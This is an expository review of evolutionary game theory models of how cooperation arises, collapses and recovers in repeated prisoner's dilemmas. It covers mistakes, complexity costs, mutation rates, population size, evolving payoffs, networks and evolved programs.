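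García and Traulsen consider cooperation relatively easy to stabilise for someone who knows every strategy that might invade, but they doubt that designers of artificial agents will have that much control. Commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent, so the designer of one agent may not know how the agents it meets can deviate.

The theorem also assumes that encounters are long enough, but making them shorter protects only defection. With these payoffs, ALLD is robust against indirect invasions when δ is below 0.25, because even a partner that responded to one act of cooperation by cooperating forever would return less, on average, than the cooperator gave up. Random matching is a more promising assumption to drop. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports high levels of cooperation when repeated games are combined with a small amount of assortment.

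### Mistakes can make a strategy stable

The argument for collapse depends on residents who never use their threat. If every player occasionally makes the wrong move, every situation comes up sooner or later, and a mutant that handles one of them badly earns less. Robert Boyd proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a deterministic strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

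TFT does not meet this condition. When one of two TFT players defects by accident, retaliating starts a run of alternating defections and earns the partner about 9.1 from that point on, while forgiving earns 12. Boyd showed that TFT meets the condition if it is modified so that a player who defects by accident accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating. The partner then earns 13 by retaliating and 12 by forgiving, so ALLC, which always forgives, is no longer neutral.

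ALLD also meets Boyd's condition. Among defectors who make mistakes, STFT sometimes responds to accidental cooperation by cooperating, which lowers its payoff. Mistakes can therefore stabilize defection as well as cooperation, and Boyd's theorem does not determine which of the two a population will reach. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* also finds that mistakes can make some conditional cooperators stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

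Rare mistakes give only weak protection, because a mutant without the threat loses payoff only in the few encounters where a mistake occurs. Suppose 500 players copy each other by pairwise comparison with w = 1, and a mutant always earns 0.01 less per encounter than the residents. Its chance of taking over is about 3% of a neutral mutant's. If it earns only 0.001 less, that figure rises to 77%, and the population drifts almost as if nobody made mistakes.

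Boyd's result means that García and van Veelen's theorem does not extend to players who make mistakes, though its conclusion may still describe how finite populations behave. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, in which strategies could remember up to five moves, produced cycles even when players made mistakes.

### Complexity costs favour defection

A complexity cost gives ALLC an edge over TFT. It also breaks the tie between any strategy with an unused punishment and a simpler one without it, in favor of the simpler one. Van Veelen and García subtracted a cost k from each automaton's game payoff for every state it has.

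If each state carries a cost, an equilibrium strategy must use all its states against its own copy, including the one that punishes defection. Van Veelen and García proved that any neutrally stable strategy must therefore open with a defection. The simplest cooperative example defects once and then cooperates for as long as its partner does. If the partner defects, it returns to its opening defection. Two such players use both of their states in every encounter and earn 10 instead of 12, before costs.

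Even this strategy is not robust. A mutant can keep both states but redirect one transition, so that it goes on cooperating after its partner defects. Because it has the same costs and payoffs as the residents, it can drift in, and ALLD can then earn 13 against it. ALLD is an ESS whenever states have a positive cost. STFT, which is neutral among defectors when states have no cost, now bears the cost of a second state that does not raise its payoff. Any mutant must exceed a fixed minimum share of the population before it can spread among defectors.

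Earlier work on small complexity costs had reached opposite conclusions for infinitely repeated games. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) compared the mutant's and resident's numbers of states only if the two earned equal payoffs against both the resident and the mutant. They found that a stable automaton must cooperate with its own copy after an initial phase. Oscar Volij (2002) compared states after a tie against the resident, before considering payoffs against the mutant, and found that only ALLD was stable. Consider a mutant that does as well as the defectors against ALLD and cooperates with its own kind, but needs extra states to do both. It can invade ALLD under Binmore and Samuelson's definition because it gains from cooperation, but its extra states prevent this under Volij's.

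According to Van Veelen and García, Binmore and Samuelson's definition is closer to what happens in small populations with low costs, and Volij's is closer to what happens in large populations with high costs. In simulations of infinitely repeated games, cooperation was close to zero when each state cost 0.1. As the cost fell, cooperation rose toward the level found without any cost, which was well short of full cooperation. One reason is that some partly cooperative strategies threaten permanent punishment, and a mutant that tests whether they will cooperate more triggers it.

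Larger populations cooperated less when the researchers fixed the cost at 0.01 per state and δ at 0.85 and varied the population from 2 to 1,024 players. As in the three-strategy example, a population of defectors can stop defecting only after a slightly disadvantaged mutant spreads by luck, which is less likely in a larger population.

### Eventual and frequent collapse

None of these results establishes how long cooperation lasts. García and van Veelen's theorem guarantees a path out of every equilibrium, and a finite population that keeps mutating will eventually take one. If the mutation scheme produced mutants without the threat a thousand times less often, the theorem would still hold, but cooperation would last about a thousand times as long, assuming neutral drift were the only way out.

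For this reason García and van Veelen recommend studying how agents find new strategies, which they consider more important than how clever the strategies are. But a strategy's design also affects what mutations can do to it. An automaton that keeps its retaliation in a separate state can lose it when a mutation redirects a single transition. If retaliation depended on the same instructions as ordinary cooperation, most mutations that weakened it would also disturb cooperation, and selection would work against them. A neutral mutant that doesn't retaliate would still exist, but reaching it might take many mutations.

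## What determines how long cooperation lasts

A population that alternates between cooperation and defection has two dwell times, one for each. If cooperation lasts 10,000 generations on average and defection lasts 1,000, the population cooperates about 91% of the time. It would cooperate just as much if both periods were a tenth as long, but it would collapse ten times as often. A high average level of cooperation can therefore come from rare collapses or from quick recoveries.

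### Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat (TFT) gives way to unconditional cooperation (ALLC) partly because two TFT players keep retaliating long after a mistake. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) recover quickly. In long games with b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% chance of error on each move, two TFT players cooperate in 50% of their moves, two WSLS players in 97% and two GTFT players in 98.5%. Two ALLC players reach 99%, so they handle mistakes only slightly better than GTFT.

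*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes the usual course of simulations with reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat (TFT) replaces the defectors, and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) then replaces TFT, as Nowak and Sigmund found in 1992.

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) can still lose its protection against defectors through drift. In a population whose members always return cooperation and forgive a defection with probability q, everyone cooperates as long as no one makes mistakes. They all earn the same whatever their q, so q can drift. In a long game, a permanent defector averages 1 + 3q per round and the residents earn 3, so the defector earns less only while q is below 2/3. If average forgiveness drifts from 0.5 to 0.8, a defector's payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.4 and defectors can invade. The safe range shrinks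 as c, what a cooperator gives up, approaches b, what its partner gains. When c is 95% of b, reciprocators can safely forgive only 5% of defections.

WSLS resists the drift to ALLC because it exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting by accident against an ALLC player, it earns T and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. In a long game it defects in about half the rounds, so an ALLC mutant earns about 1.5 per round among WSLS players, who earn about 2.9 from each other. The main threat to WSLS is unconditional defection (ALLD), which alternately earns T and P against it. With b = 3 and c = 1, ALLD averages 2.5, which is too little to invade, but it earns more than the residents once c exceeds half of b.

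Baek and colleagues compared memory-one strategies with simpler reactive strategies in populations of 100, with mistakes in 1% of moves and rare mutations. They simulated the two types separately, and either required strategies to respond to each situation with certainty or let them cooperate with any probability.

Reactive players mostly defected when their responses were deterministic. In one example, the population spent 62% of its time playing "always defect" (ALLD). Probabilistic responses made generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) possible, and cooperation then lasted for long periods if its cost was low. Memory-one players sustained cooperation even better because they could use win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which reached almost 100% of the population when the cost was low and selection was strong. As the cost approached half the benefit, ALLD became the most common strategy again.

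Allowing memory-one players to respond probabilistically reduced cooperation when cooperating lowered a player's own payoff only slightly. With probabilistic responses, some mutants do only slightly worse than win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) and can spread by chance, and always-defect (ALLD) may invade them more easily than it invades WSLS. With definite responses, every mutant differs from WSLS in at least one entire response and does much worse.

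Extortionate strategies always take a larger share of the gains from cooperation than their partner gets. They can help cooperation start because they never earn less than a defector they meet, so they can drift into a population of defectors. More cooperative strategies can then replace them. Extortionate strategies don't last because they never cooperate first, so they earn only P, the payoff for mutual defection, from each other.

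### How often mutants arrive

Baek and colleagues assumed that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Many other studies do the same because it makes the calculations much faster. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) dropped this assumption and found high levels of cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

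Most of the simulations had 100 or 200 players with reactive strategies, who copied each other by pairwise comparison with w = 10. When players chose every new strategy at random, they cooperated half the time. As mutation became rarer, cooperation first fell almost to zero, because defectors did best in a random mixture of strategies. It then jumped to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around one in ten, peaked at about one in a hundred, and fell again at around one in 10,000.

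Tkadlec and colleagues tested a simplified model with three strategies: always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC), and a form of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) that forgives one defection in ten. They set the benefit of cooperation to b = 1 and its cost to c = 0.7. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, players cooperated roughly 90% of the time. At rates of 0.4% and below, almost all players defected.

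Frequent mutation helps cooperation last in two ways. In a population of defectors, it keeps introducing GTFT players, so there are more often enough of them to profit from meeting each other. In a population of GTFT players, it keeps introducing defectors, which gives GTFT an advantage over ALLC because an ALLC player loses 0.7 per round to a defector, while a GTFT player loses only 0.07. If 3% of the population defects, GTFT is ahead by about 0.019 per round. An ALLC player that compares itself with a GTFT player then switches with a probability of 55%, compared with 45% for a switch in the other direction. This small difference favours GTFT in every generation, so the population no longer drifts freely towards ALLC.

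When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. This further supports the explanation that rare mutation had harmed cooperation only because ALLC could drift in.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) found that mutation did not increase cooperation in populations of 100. Cooperation fell from 83% without mutation to 76% when 30% of updates were mutations, a drop only slightly larger than the combined standard error of the two figures. The high rate without mutation left little room for improvement. Tkadlec and colleagues suspect that several earlier studies missed the benefit of mutation for the same reason.

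### Larger populations

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. Calculating every agent's payoff against every other agent would have taken too long, so each agent picked one random partner per generation and played an infinitely long game with it. Other agents could pick it too, so each agent played two games on average. Then all agents updated their strategies at once. With probability μ, an agent took a random new strategy. Otherwise, it compared its payoff with a random role model's and used the usual pairwise comparison rule to decide whether to copy the role model's strategy.

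The agents used memory-one strategies whose four probabilities all lay between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so every agent made occasional mistakes. Nowak biased mutation towards the ends of this range by giving each probability in a new strategy a one-in-three chance of being 0.0001 and the same chance of being 0.9999, and otherwise choosing it at random from the values in between.

To measure dwell times, Nowak used a donation game in which a cooperator lost 95% as much as its partner gained. A population entered the cooperative state when its cooperation rate rose above 90% and left it when the rate fell below 70%. It entered the defecting state below 10% and left it above 30%. Otherwise it counted as intermediate. The separate thresholds prevented small fluctuations from counting as collapses. Nowak ran each setting ten times for 100 million generations.

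With w = 10, mutation had opposite effects on cooperative periods in small and large populations:

| Population | Effect of more frequent mutation on cooperative periods |
|---|---|
| 100 | They became steadily shorter |
| 500 | They shortened, then recovered to about 15,000 generations near μ = 0.0005, slightly less than with very rare mutation |
| 1,000 | They reached about 50,000 generations near μ = 0.0003, some 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation |

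At still higher rates, cooperative periods became shorter in the larger populations too.

The length of defecting periods changed much more with the mutation rate. When mutation was very rare, they lasted about 270,000 generations in populations of 100 and 80,000 in populations of 1,000. Near μ = 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

Cooperation increased mostly because populations recovered from defection more quickly. When mutation was very rare, a population of 1,000 cooperated for about 20,000 generations at a time and defected for 80,000, so cooperation took up about a fifth of the time. Lengthening only the cooperative periods to 50,000 generations would raise that share to 38%, while shortening only the defecting periods to 300 would raise it to more than 98%.

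In Nowak's populations of 100, mutation raised the average level of cooperation even though it shortened cooperative periods, so the gain must have come from faster recovery. This suggests a correction to the explanation that Tkadlec and colleagues gave for small populations. However, the two studies used different costs and strategies, and the slower drift to ALLC may still matter in small populations when the cost of cooperation is lower.

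With stronger selection (w = 100), populations of 1,000 spent nearly all their time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05. They cooperated more than 90% of the time at rates as low as 0.0003.

### Why size matters

According to Nowak, cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards too much forgiveness. In a large population, frequent mutation keeps strategies diverse, which slows this drift. Some of these strategies exploit the most forgiving players, so stricter reciprocators earn slightly more.

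A slight advantage has more effect in a large population, where chance matters less. Suppose an overly forgiving mutant earns 0.001 less per round than the residents and w = 10. Relative to a neutral mutant's, its chance of taking over is 58% in a population of 100 and 0.05% in a population of 1,000. The same diversity can therefore protect a large population but leave a small one vulnerable to drift.

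Small populations also favor strategies that harm others. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a strategy can succeed there by earning more than its few rivals, even if everyone earns little. In the extreme case of two players, one can get ahead by giving up one unit of its own payoff to lower the other's by two.

Size helps cooperation here because mutants arrive often. With 1,000 agents and μ = 0.01, ten mutants arrive in every generation, so several reciprocators can be present at once. Larger populations defected more in the three-strategy cycle and in the simulations with complexity costs, where mutants were rare and the population could leave defection only if one mutant's descendants spread by luck. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large population with ALLD, GTFT and ALLC spends virtually all its time defecting if mutations are rare enough.

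### The limits of the result

Nowak found high cooperation at costs of up to 99.7% of the benefit in populations of 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Cooperation collapsed almost completely as the cost rose from 99.7% to 99.8%. At a cost of 99.7%, mutual cooperation earns each agent 0.3% of the benefit per round, so an agent exploited once needs more than 300 rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for it. Near this limit, some populations kept cooperating while others with the same settings did not.

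The population size needed to sustain cooperation depends on the strength of selection, w. At a cost of 99%, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 when w was 10, but populations of 1,000 could sustain it when w was 100. Much stronger selection reduced cooperation. At w = 10,000, populations of 100 cooperated at most 15% of the time, and larger ones did well only in a narrow range of high mutation rates. Agents who almost never copy a less successful neighbour have difficulty leaving defection.

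Mutation can also be too frequent. Above a rate of about 0.05, random changes replaced successful strategies faster than selection could spread them, and populations of 1,000 agents remained in the intermediate state. Biologists call this kind of limit an error threshold.

The bias towards extreme probabilities matters too. When Nowak drew new strategies uniformly instead, many games no longer reached high payoffs. For example, when cooperation costs 95% of its benefit, reciprocators can forgive at most 5% of defections. Two agents who forgive that often recover slowly from each lapse, so they cooperate in only 83% of their moves if they return cooperation 99% of the time, but in 99.8% if they return it 99.99% of the time. A uniform draw rarely produces a probability as high as 99.99%.

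Raising the minimum error rate from 0.01% to about 1% also reduced cooperation in some of Nowak's prisoner's dilemmas. The games were very long. The results were essentially the same when each game had a 0.001 probability of ending after each round, but such games still last 1,000 rounds on average. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect cooperation with these payoffs among agents who meet only a few times.

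### Which mutants arise

Nowak's mutants could have any strategy, regardless of the agent's previous one, but in a program or a genome, some changes are much easier than others. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) showed that such differences can matter even when mutations are very rare. With only two strategies, a large enough difference between the two mutation rates can outweigh any payoff disadvantage, unless selection is infinitely strong.

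One study compared two kinds of mutation among the eight deterministic strategies that specify an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. When every strategy could mutate into every other, tit-for-tat (TFT) was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, TFT was the most common over a much narrower range, and cooperation declined.

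TFT differs from ALLC only in its reply to defection, so a single mutation can turn it into ALLC. ALLD has to change both its opening move and its reply to cooperation to become TFT. Mutations that change one part of a strategy at a time, which are more realistic, therefore still allow the first step of collapse but prevent the population from recovering directly.

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), reciprocity never arose through mutation alone. But when the experimenters added about one reciprocating robot per generation, selection maintained reciprocity in all 15 simulations, which led to relatively high levels of helping.

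A shortage of suitable mutants can also protect a strategy that looks weak. Baek and colleagues found that, at intermediate costs and under weak selection, the most favoured memory-one strategy cooperated only after a partner had exploited it. ALLD would beat this strategy. But they drew mutants' cooperation probabilities from a continuous range, so almost every mutant cooperated at least occasionally and earned less than the residents. Knowing which strategies can beat a resident is therefore a poor guide to its dwell time unless one also knows how often they appear.

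### Longer memory

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies players who respond to their partner's last two or three moves. It identifies which of these players' strategies are partner strategies, meaning that the strategy never defects first and no opponent can earn more against it than by cooperating.

When players remember two rounds, the conditions limit how much a player may forgive. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner strategy can cooperate at most two thirds of the time after two defections, and at most five sixths of the time after one defection and one cooperation, averaged over the two possible orders. The second limit stops an opponent from profiting by alternating between cooperation and defection. Over two rounds, a steady cooperator earns 4. An alternator loses 1 by cooperating once and gains 3 each time the partner cooperates, so it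 earns more than 4 if the partner cooperates more than 5/3 times on average.

Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players with rare mutations, starting from defection. Longer memory increased cooperation among players who could respond to the order of their partner's moves. It had almost no effect on cooperation among players who only counted how often their partner had cooperated, although counting is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

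Cooperation can still break down in the usual way when players have longer memory. Partner strategies can forgive only up to a limit, but nothing penalises players for drifting past it, since all players who never defect first cooperate with each other. The simulations also did not penalise longer memory, and a penalty for complexity would favour simpler strategies.

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, reached a similar result for groups whose members repeatedly pay into a common pool. They calculated the share of cooperative strategies that can resist every mutant that fails to sustain cooperation. Longer memory increased this share in small groups, while larger groups made cooperation harder. Their measure does not count ALLC as a threat, because a population of ALLC players sustains cooperation, so it gives little indication of how soon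 drift would expose a population to defectors.

### Meeting similar agents

Assortment affects both dwell times. With assortment, an agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In the earlier game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, a rare TFT player among defectors earns 3 per round from its own kind and 0.75 from defectors, for an average of 0.75 + 2.25r. The defectors earn 1. When r exceeds 1/9, TFT does better from the start and no longer depends on chance to become common.

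The same amount of assortment makes collapse less likely, because defectors meet each other more often and have fewer cooperators to exploit. At r = 1/9, defectors can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC only if ALLC's share exceeds 2/3, compared with 5/9 under random matching. Protecting a population made up entirely of ALLC would require r to reach c/b, which is 1/3 here. A little assortment can therefore protect reciprocators much more than unconditional cooperators.

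*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports high cooperation in repeated games with a little assortment, meaning that agents were slightly more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy. The agents cooperated through conditional strategies. The benefit of assortment depends on who meets whom, so it could disappear if the agents later mixed at random.

### Frequent mutation and the instability theorem

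These findings do not contradict the theorem that every strategy can be overturned by some sequence of mutants, because García and van Veelen's proof does not cover players who make mistakes, and Nowak's agents always make some. Cooperation in Nowak's simulations still collapsed. In the measured populations, it lasted at most about 50,000 generations on average.

Frequent mutation makes a population less likely to leave cooperation by the path that the theorem guarantees. That path usually starts with a mutant that no longer retaliates against defectors. The mutant earns the same as the residents only while everyone else cooperates, so it earns less than they do if new defectors arrive in every generation.

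Tkadlec and colleagues stress that neither cooperation nor defection is stable in theory, because suitable mutants can overturn either. In their simulations, however, mutation favored cooperation. Occasional reciprocators among defectors can profit from meeting each other, which shortens periods of defection, while occasional defectors among reciprocators make retaliation worthwhile, which helps sustain cooperation.

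In a population of artificial agents selected by payoff, removing every defector as soon as it appears would eliminate the advantage that retaliating agents have over agents that always cooperate (ALLC). ALLC could then spread by drift, and the population would depend entirely on this removal to keep exploiters out.

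## Collapse when the payoffs change along with the strategies

Cooperation can also collapse because its success changes the payoffs. With fixed payoffs, defectors usually take over after unconditional cooperators have replaced the players who retaliate. If the payoffs can change, defectors may be able to invade a population in which everyone still retaliates.

In the donation game, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players each earn b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A permanent defector (ALLD) who meets a TFT player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. TFT therefore resists ALLD if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is at least b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

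Suppose δ = 0.5, so that encounters last two rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT players earn 4 from each other, and a defector earns only 3 from them. With b = 10 and c = 7, mutual cooperation yields 3 per round instead of 2, so TFT players earn 6 from each other. But a defector now earns 10 from them, so defectors can invade.

### Payoffs that evolve

This example only illustrates the mechanism. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) studied it in a different model, where games lasted forever and b and c changed through mutation and selection. Each of 100 players inherited a memory-one strategy and its own values of b and c. A player gained its own b whenever its partner cooperated and lost its own c whenever it cooperated itself. A higher b therefore increased what a player gained from its partner's cooperation without changing what its partner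 gained.

Stewart and Plotkin assumed that larger benefits come with larger costs, according to b = γc + k. They set γ to 1.25 and started at b = 3 and c = 1, so k = 1.75. Players copied each other by pairwise comparison with w = 1, and mutations were rare. Only strategies mutated until the population reached equilibrium. After that, half of the mutations introduced a random new strategy, and the other half changed b by up to 0.1 in either direction, with a matching change in c.

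Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100,000 such populations. Cooperative strategies dominated at first, but after the payoffs began to evolve, b and c rose and defection became dominant. The average payoff often fell as well, depending on γ, even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than before. They plot the declines in cooperation and average payoff over time but do not give percentages.

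Both b and c rise because mutants with higher values earn more among cooperators. A mutant whose b is 0.1 higher has a c that is 0.08 higher, so it earns 0.02 more per round from each partner. The model adds up the payoffs from all 99 partners, which gives the mutant a lead of about 2 and an 86% probability of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

As b and c rise, however, b/c falls from 3 towards 1.25, and fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion. Let p with a subscript be the probability of cooperating after a given outcome, with the player's own move first. A strategy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium if

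p_DC < (b/c)(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < (b/c − 1)(1 − p_CD).

Both conditions become stricter as b/c falls. ALLD can invade win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) once c exceeds half of b, and WSLS fails the second condition at about b = 4.7 and c = 2.3. The table shows the share of each group that consists of Nash equilibria, calculated from these conditions and the corresponding ones for strategies that always defect after mutual defection.

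| c | b | b − c | b/c | Share of cooperative strategies | Share of defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 38% | 23% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

Between the first row and the last, the reward for mutual cooperation more than doubles, but a random mutant becomes much more likely to find a cooperative population it can exploit. Once defection has taken over, selection does little to reverse the change, because players who defect against each other neither lose c nor gain b.

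### When the collapse does not follow

The collapse did not depend on the exact settings. It also occurred with γ at 1.5, 1.75 and 2, under weak selection, when strategies mutated in small steps, and when payoffs mutated a thousand times less often than strategies.

Whether cooperation collapsed depended on how costs and benefits were linked. When the cost c stayed at 1 and only the benefit b could change, b/c rose and cooperation remained stable. When γ was below 1, costs rose faster than benefits, so mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff when both were low. Populations that started at b = 6 and c = 5 with γ = 0.75 mostly defected at first. Selection then lowered c to zero, which removed the dilemma, and cooperators took over.

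Cooperation also increased when each player's genes determined the benefit b that its partner received. A player who gives less lowers its own cost c, while its partner bears the loss. Selection therefore lowers both b and c, which raises b/c. Mutual cooperation then yields a lower payoff but is harder to exploit. The collapse therefore threatens agents that become better at using each other's help, but not necessarily agents that become more helpful, even though b usually stands for what a cooperator gives.

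As an example of agents that can improve in this way, Stewart and Plotkin give the Vibrionaceae, a family of marine bacteria that share iron-collecting molecules. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake of these molecules increases both the benefit it receives and its metabolic burden.

Stewart and Plotkin's populations were small and their mutations rare. Larger populations with more frequent mutation might not collapse. With γ = 1.25, the cost never exceeds 80% of the benefit, and Nowak's populations of 1,000 kept cooperating at higher fixed cost-to-benefit ratios when mutation was frequent.

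In another version of the model, a player who cooperated with a defector could recover part of the lost benefit, and the amount recovered could evolve too. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the amount recovered then grew until the prisoner's dilemma became a snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Most populations ended up with strategies that alternate between cooperation and defection.

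### A resource that cooperators restore

Payoffs can also change without any mutation if they depend on a resource that the population uses. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a resource whose condition n ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). If x is the share of cooperators, the resource changes according to

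dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it. With θ = 2, the resource improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

In the main version of the model, defection has a higher payoff than cooperation when the resource is full and a lower one when it is depleted. Cooperators spread while the resource is depleted and gradually restore it. Defectors then spread and deplete it again, and the cycle repeats. The players don't remember past encounters, so the cycle involves neither retaliation nor the loss of retaliation through drift.

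Whether the cycle lasts depends on the payoffs. Let the subscript 0 stand for the depleted state and 1 for the full one. The swings grow if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

When the resource is full, the left side compares a player's gain from defecting against a defector with its gain from defecting against a cooperator. The right side makes the same comparison for cooperating when the resource is depleted. If the left side is larger, the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving to the next. If the right side is larger, the swings shrink and the population settles at a stable mixture. With θ = 2, a third of that mixture cooperates, just enough to maintain the resource.

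The cycle requires cooperators to earn more than defectors when the resource is depleted, even if there is only one cooperator. If a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors, everyone ends up defecting and the resource stays depleted. How fast the resource changes does not affect which outcome occurs.

### Prosperous networks

Cooperation in a network can change who interacts with whom. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) simulated 100 agents, in which each cooperator lost c per neighbour to give that neighbour b = 3c. At every step, a newcomer picked a role model, favouring agents with high payoffs, and nearly always copied its strategy. The newcomer linked to the role model with probability 0.6 and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. An agent chosen at random then left the network.

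With q = 0.85, cooperators built dense networks because newcomers preferred to copy well-connected cooperators and linked to their neighbours. A defector there collected b from many cooperators without giving anything in return, so newcomers soon copied defectors instead. Once only defectors remained, nobody earned anything, so well-connected agents no longer attracted more newcomers than isolated ones and the network broke up. It recovered when a few cooperators happened to link up and began to attract newcomers.

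Cooperation was more stable in sparser networks, but agents earned less because they had fewer partners. At q = 0.6, cooperators lived in separate groups, which made it hard for defectors to spread, and the population switched between cooperation and defection about a hundred times less often than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. Total payoffs were highest close to the value of q at which switches were most frequent, because the periods of defection were short. When q was near 1, the network behaved like a population that mixes at random, and defectors dominated.

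Cavaliere and colleagues kept the linking probabilities fixed, but Akçay (2018) let them evolve in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*. In this model, offspring always link to their parent, and they inherit one probability of linking to the parent's partners and another of linking to anyone else. Cooperators divide a fixed total benefit among their partners.

Populations that started with very few random links quickly became cooperative. Almost any partner was then worth having, so agents that made more random links earned more, and selection favored making them. Cooperation collapsed because the added random links made cooperators less likely to meet each other, removing the assortment that had allowed cooperation to spread.

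Charging agents for each link could prevent the collapse, although the charge had to be higher when cooperation was more valuable. With a total benefit of 2 per cooperator, a charge of 0.4 per link made the population more cooperative but left its members worse off on average than they were without one. If cooperators gave each partner a fixed benefit instead of dividing a fixed total, charging for links did not prevent the collapse.

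Akçay expects a similar problem when agents choose their partners. In a highly cooperative population, an agent gains almost nothing by choosing carefully, so selection does not maintain careful choice.

A network close to collapse may still look cooperative. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) looked for warning signs by introducing a single defector under gradually changing conditions. As the risk of collapse grew, the community took longer on average to eliminate the defector. An observer could therefore judge the risk of collapse better from how quickly a population eliminates a defector than from its current level of cooperation.

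### Selection and the conditions for cooperation

When agents are selected by payoff, cooperation spreads because it earns higher payoffs under particular conditions, such as when cooperators give up little relative to the benefit they provide, when a resource is depleted, or when the network is sparse. Selection does not preserve those conditions. An agent that makes more random links gains from them immediately, while the resulting loss of assortment harms the whole population later. Depleting a shared resource can likewise benefit an agent immediately and harm the population later.

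Changing payoffs can also help cooperation. In a stochastic game, the players' choices determine which game they play next. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues note in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that cooperation can evolve there even if it could not evolve in any of the separate games. If defecting moves a group into a less valuable game, the defector loses future gains along with everyone else, on top of any losses from retaliation. The effect depends on the game. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) found that such changes helped cooperation in the donation game but could hinder it in public goods and snowdrift games.

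One objection to the models of collapse is that agents often cannot change their payoffs. A programmer can fix b and c in a simulation, and the operator of a market can set its fees. Stewart and Plotkin's mechanism cannot begin under such rules, although cooperation can still collapse through drift. The objection is weaker where agents share a resource, because their use of it can change their payoffs. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of a fishery, where the reward for intensive fishing depends on the remaining stock, and the stock depends on how many boats fish intensively.

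An institution can also adjust payoffs to counteract the feedback. In one of Weitz and colleagues' examples of a growing cycle, a lone cooperator earns 1 when the resource is depleted. By their condition, a subsidy that raised this payoff above 1.5 would make the population settle at a stable mixture instead.

Weak enforcement may not be enough to sustain cooperation. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* models a shared resource with inspections and punishment. In one case with little inspection or punishment, cooperators restored the resource, defection increased again because it carried little risk, and the cycle continued.

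## Cooperation in evolved programs, neural networks and robots

Most of the agents described so far follow simple rules, such as copying the partner's last move. Longer programs, neural networks and robots can respond to much more of what happens to them, so they might sustain cooperation where simple rules fail to. García and van Veelen doubt that intelligence alone can end the cycles, and the longest experiments support them. The few experiments reported to produce lasting cooperation differ in how long they ran, which mutants could arise and which opponents the agents met. In all of them, evolution acted directly on behaviour, not on a reward function from which the agents then learned.

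### Evolved programs and short runs

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by scoring candidates, letting the better ones have more offspring, and mixing and mutating their genes. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this method to players who based each move on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 possible histories. Each player had one gene per history, which set its next move, and six more genes that stood in for the missing history at the start of a game. These 70 genes allow about 10²¹ different strategies.

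Axelrod first bred populations of 20 players against eight fixed strategies from his second tournament. After 50 generations, most of the evolved players made the same choice as tit-for-tat (TFT) 95% of the time. In 11 of 40 runs, however, the typical player scored substantially higher than TFT. It opened by defecting, used the opponent's response to identify it, exploited one of the eight, and established mutual cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod noted that such players would undermine their own success if the strategy they exploited could become rarer, which was impossible in this experiment because the opponents never changed.

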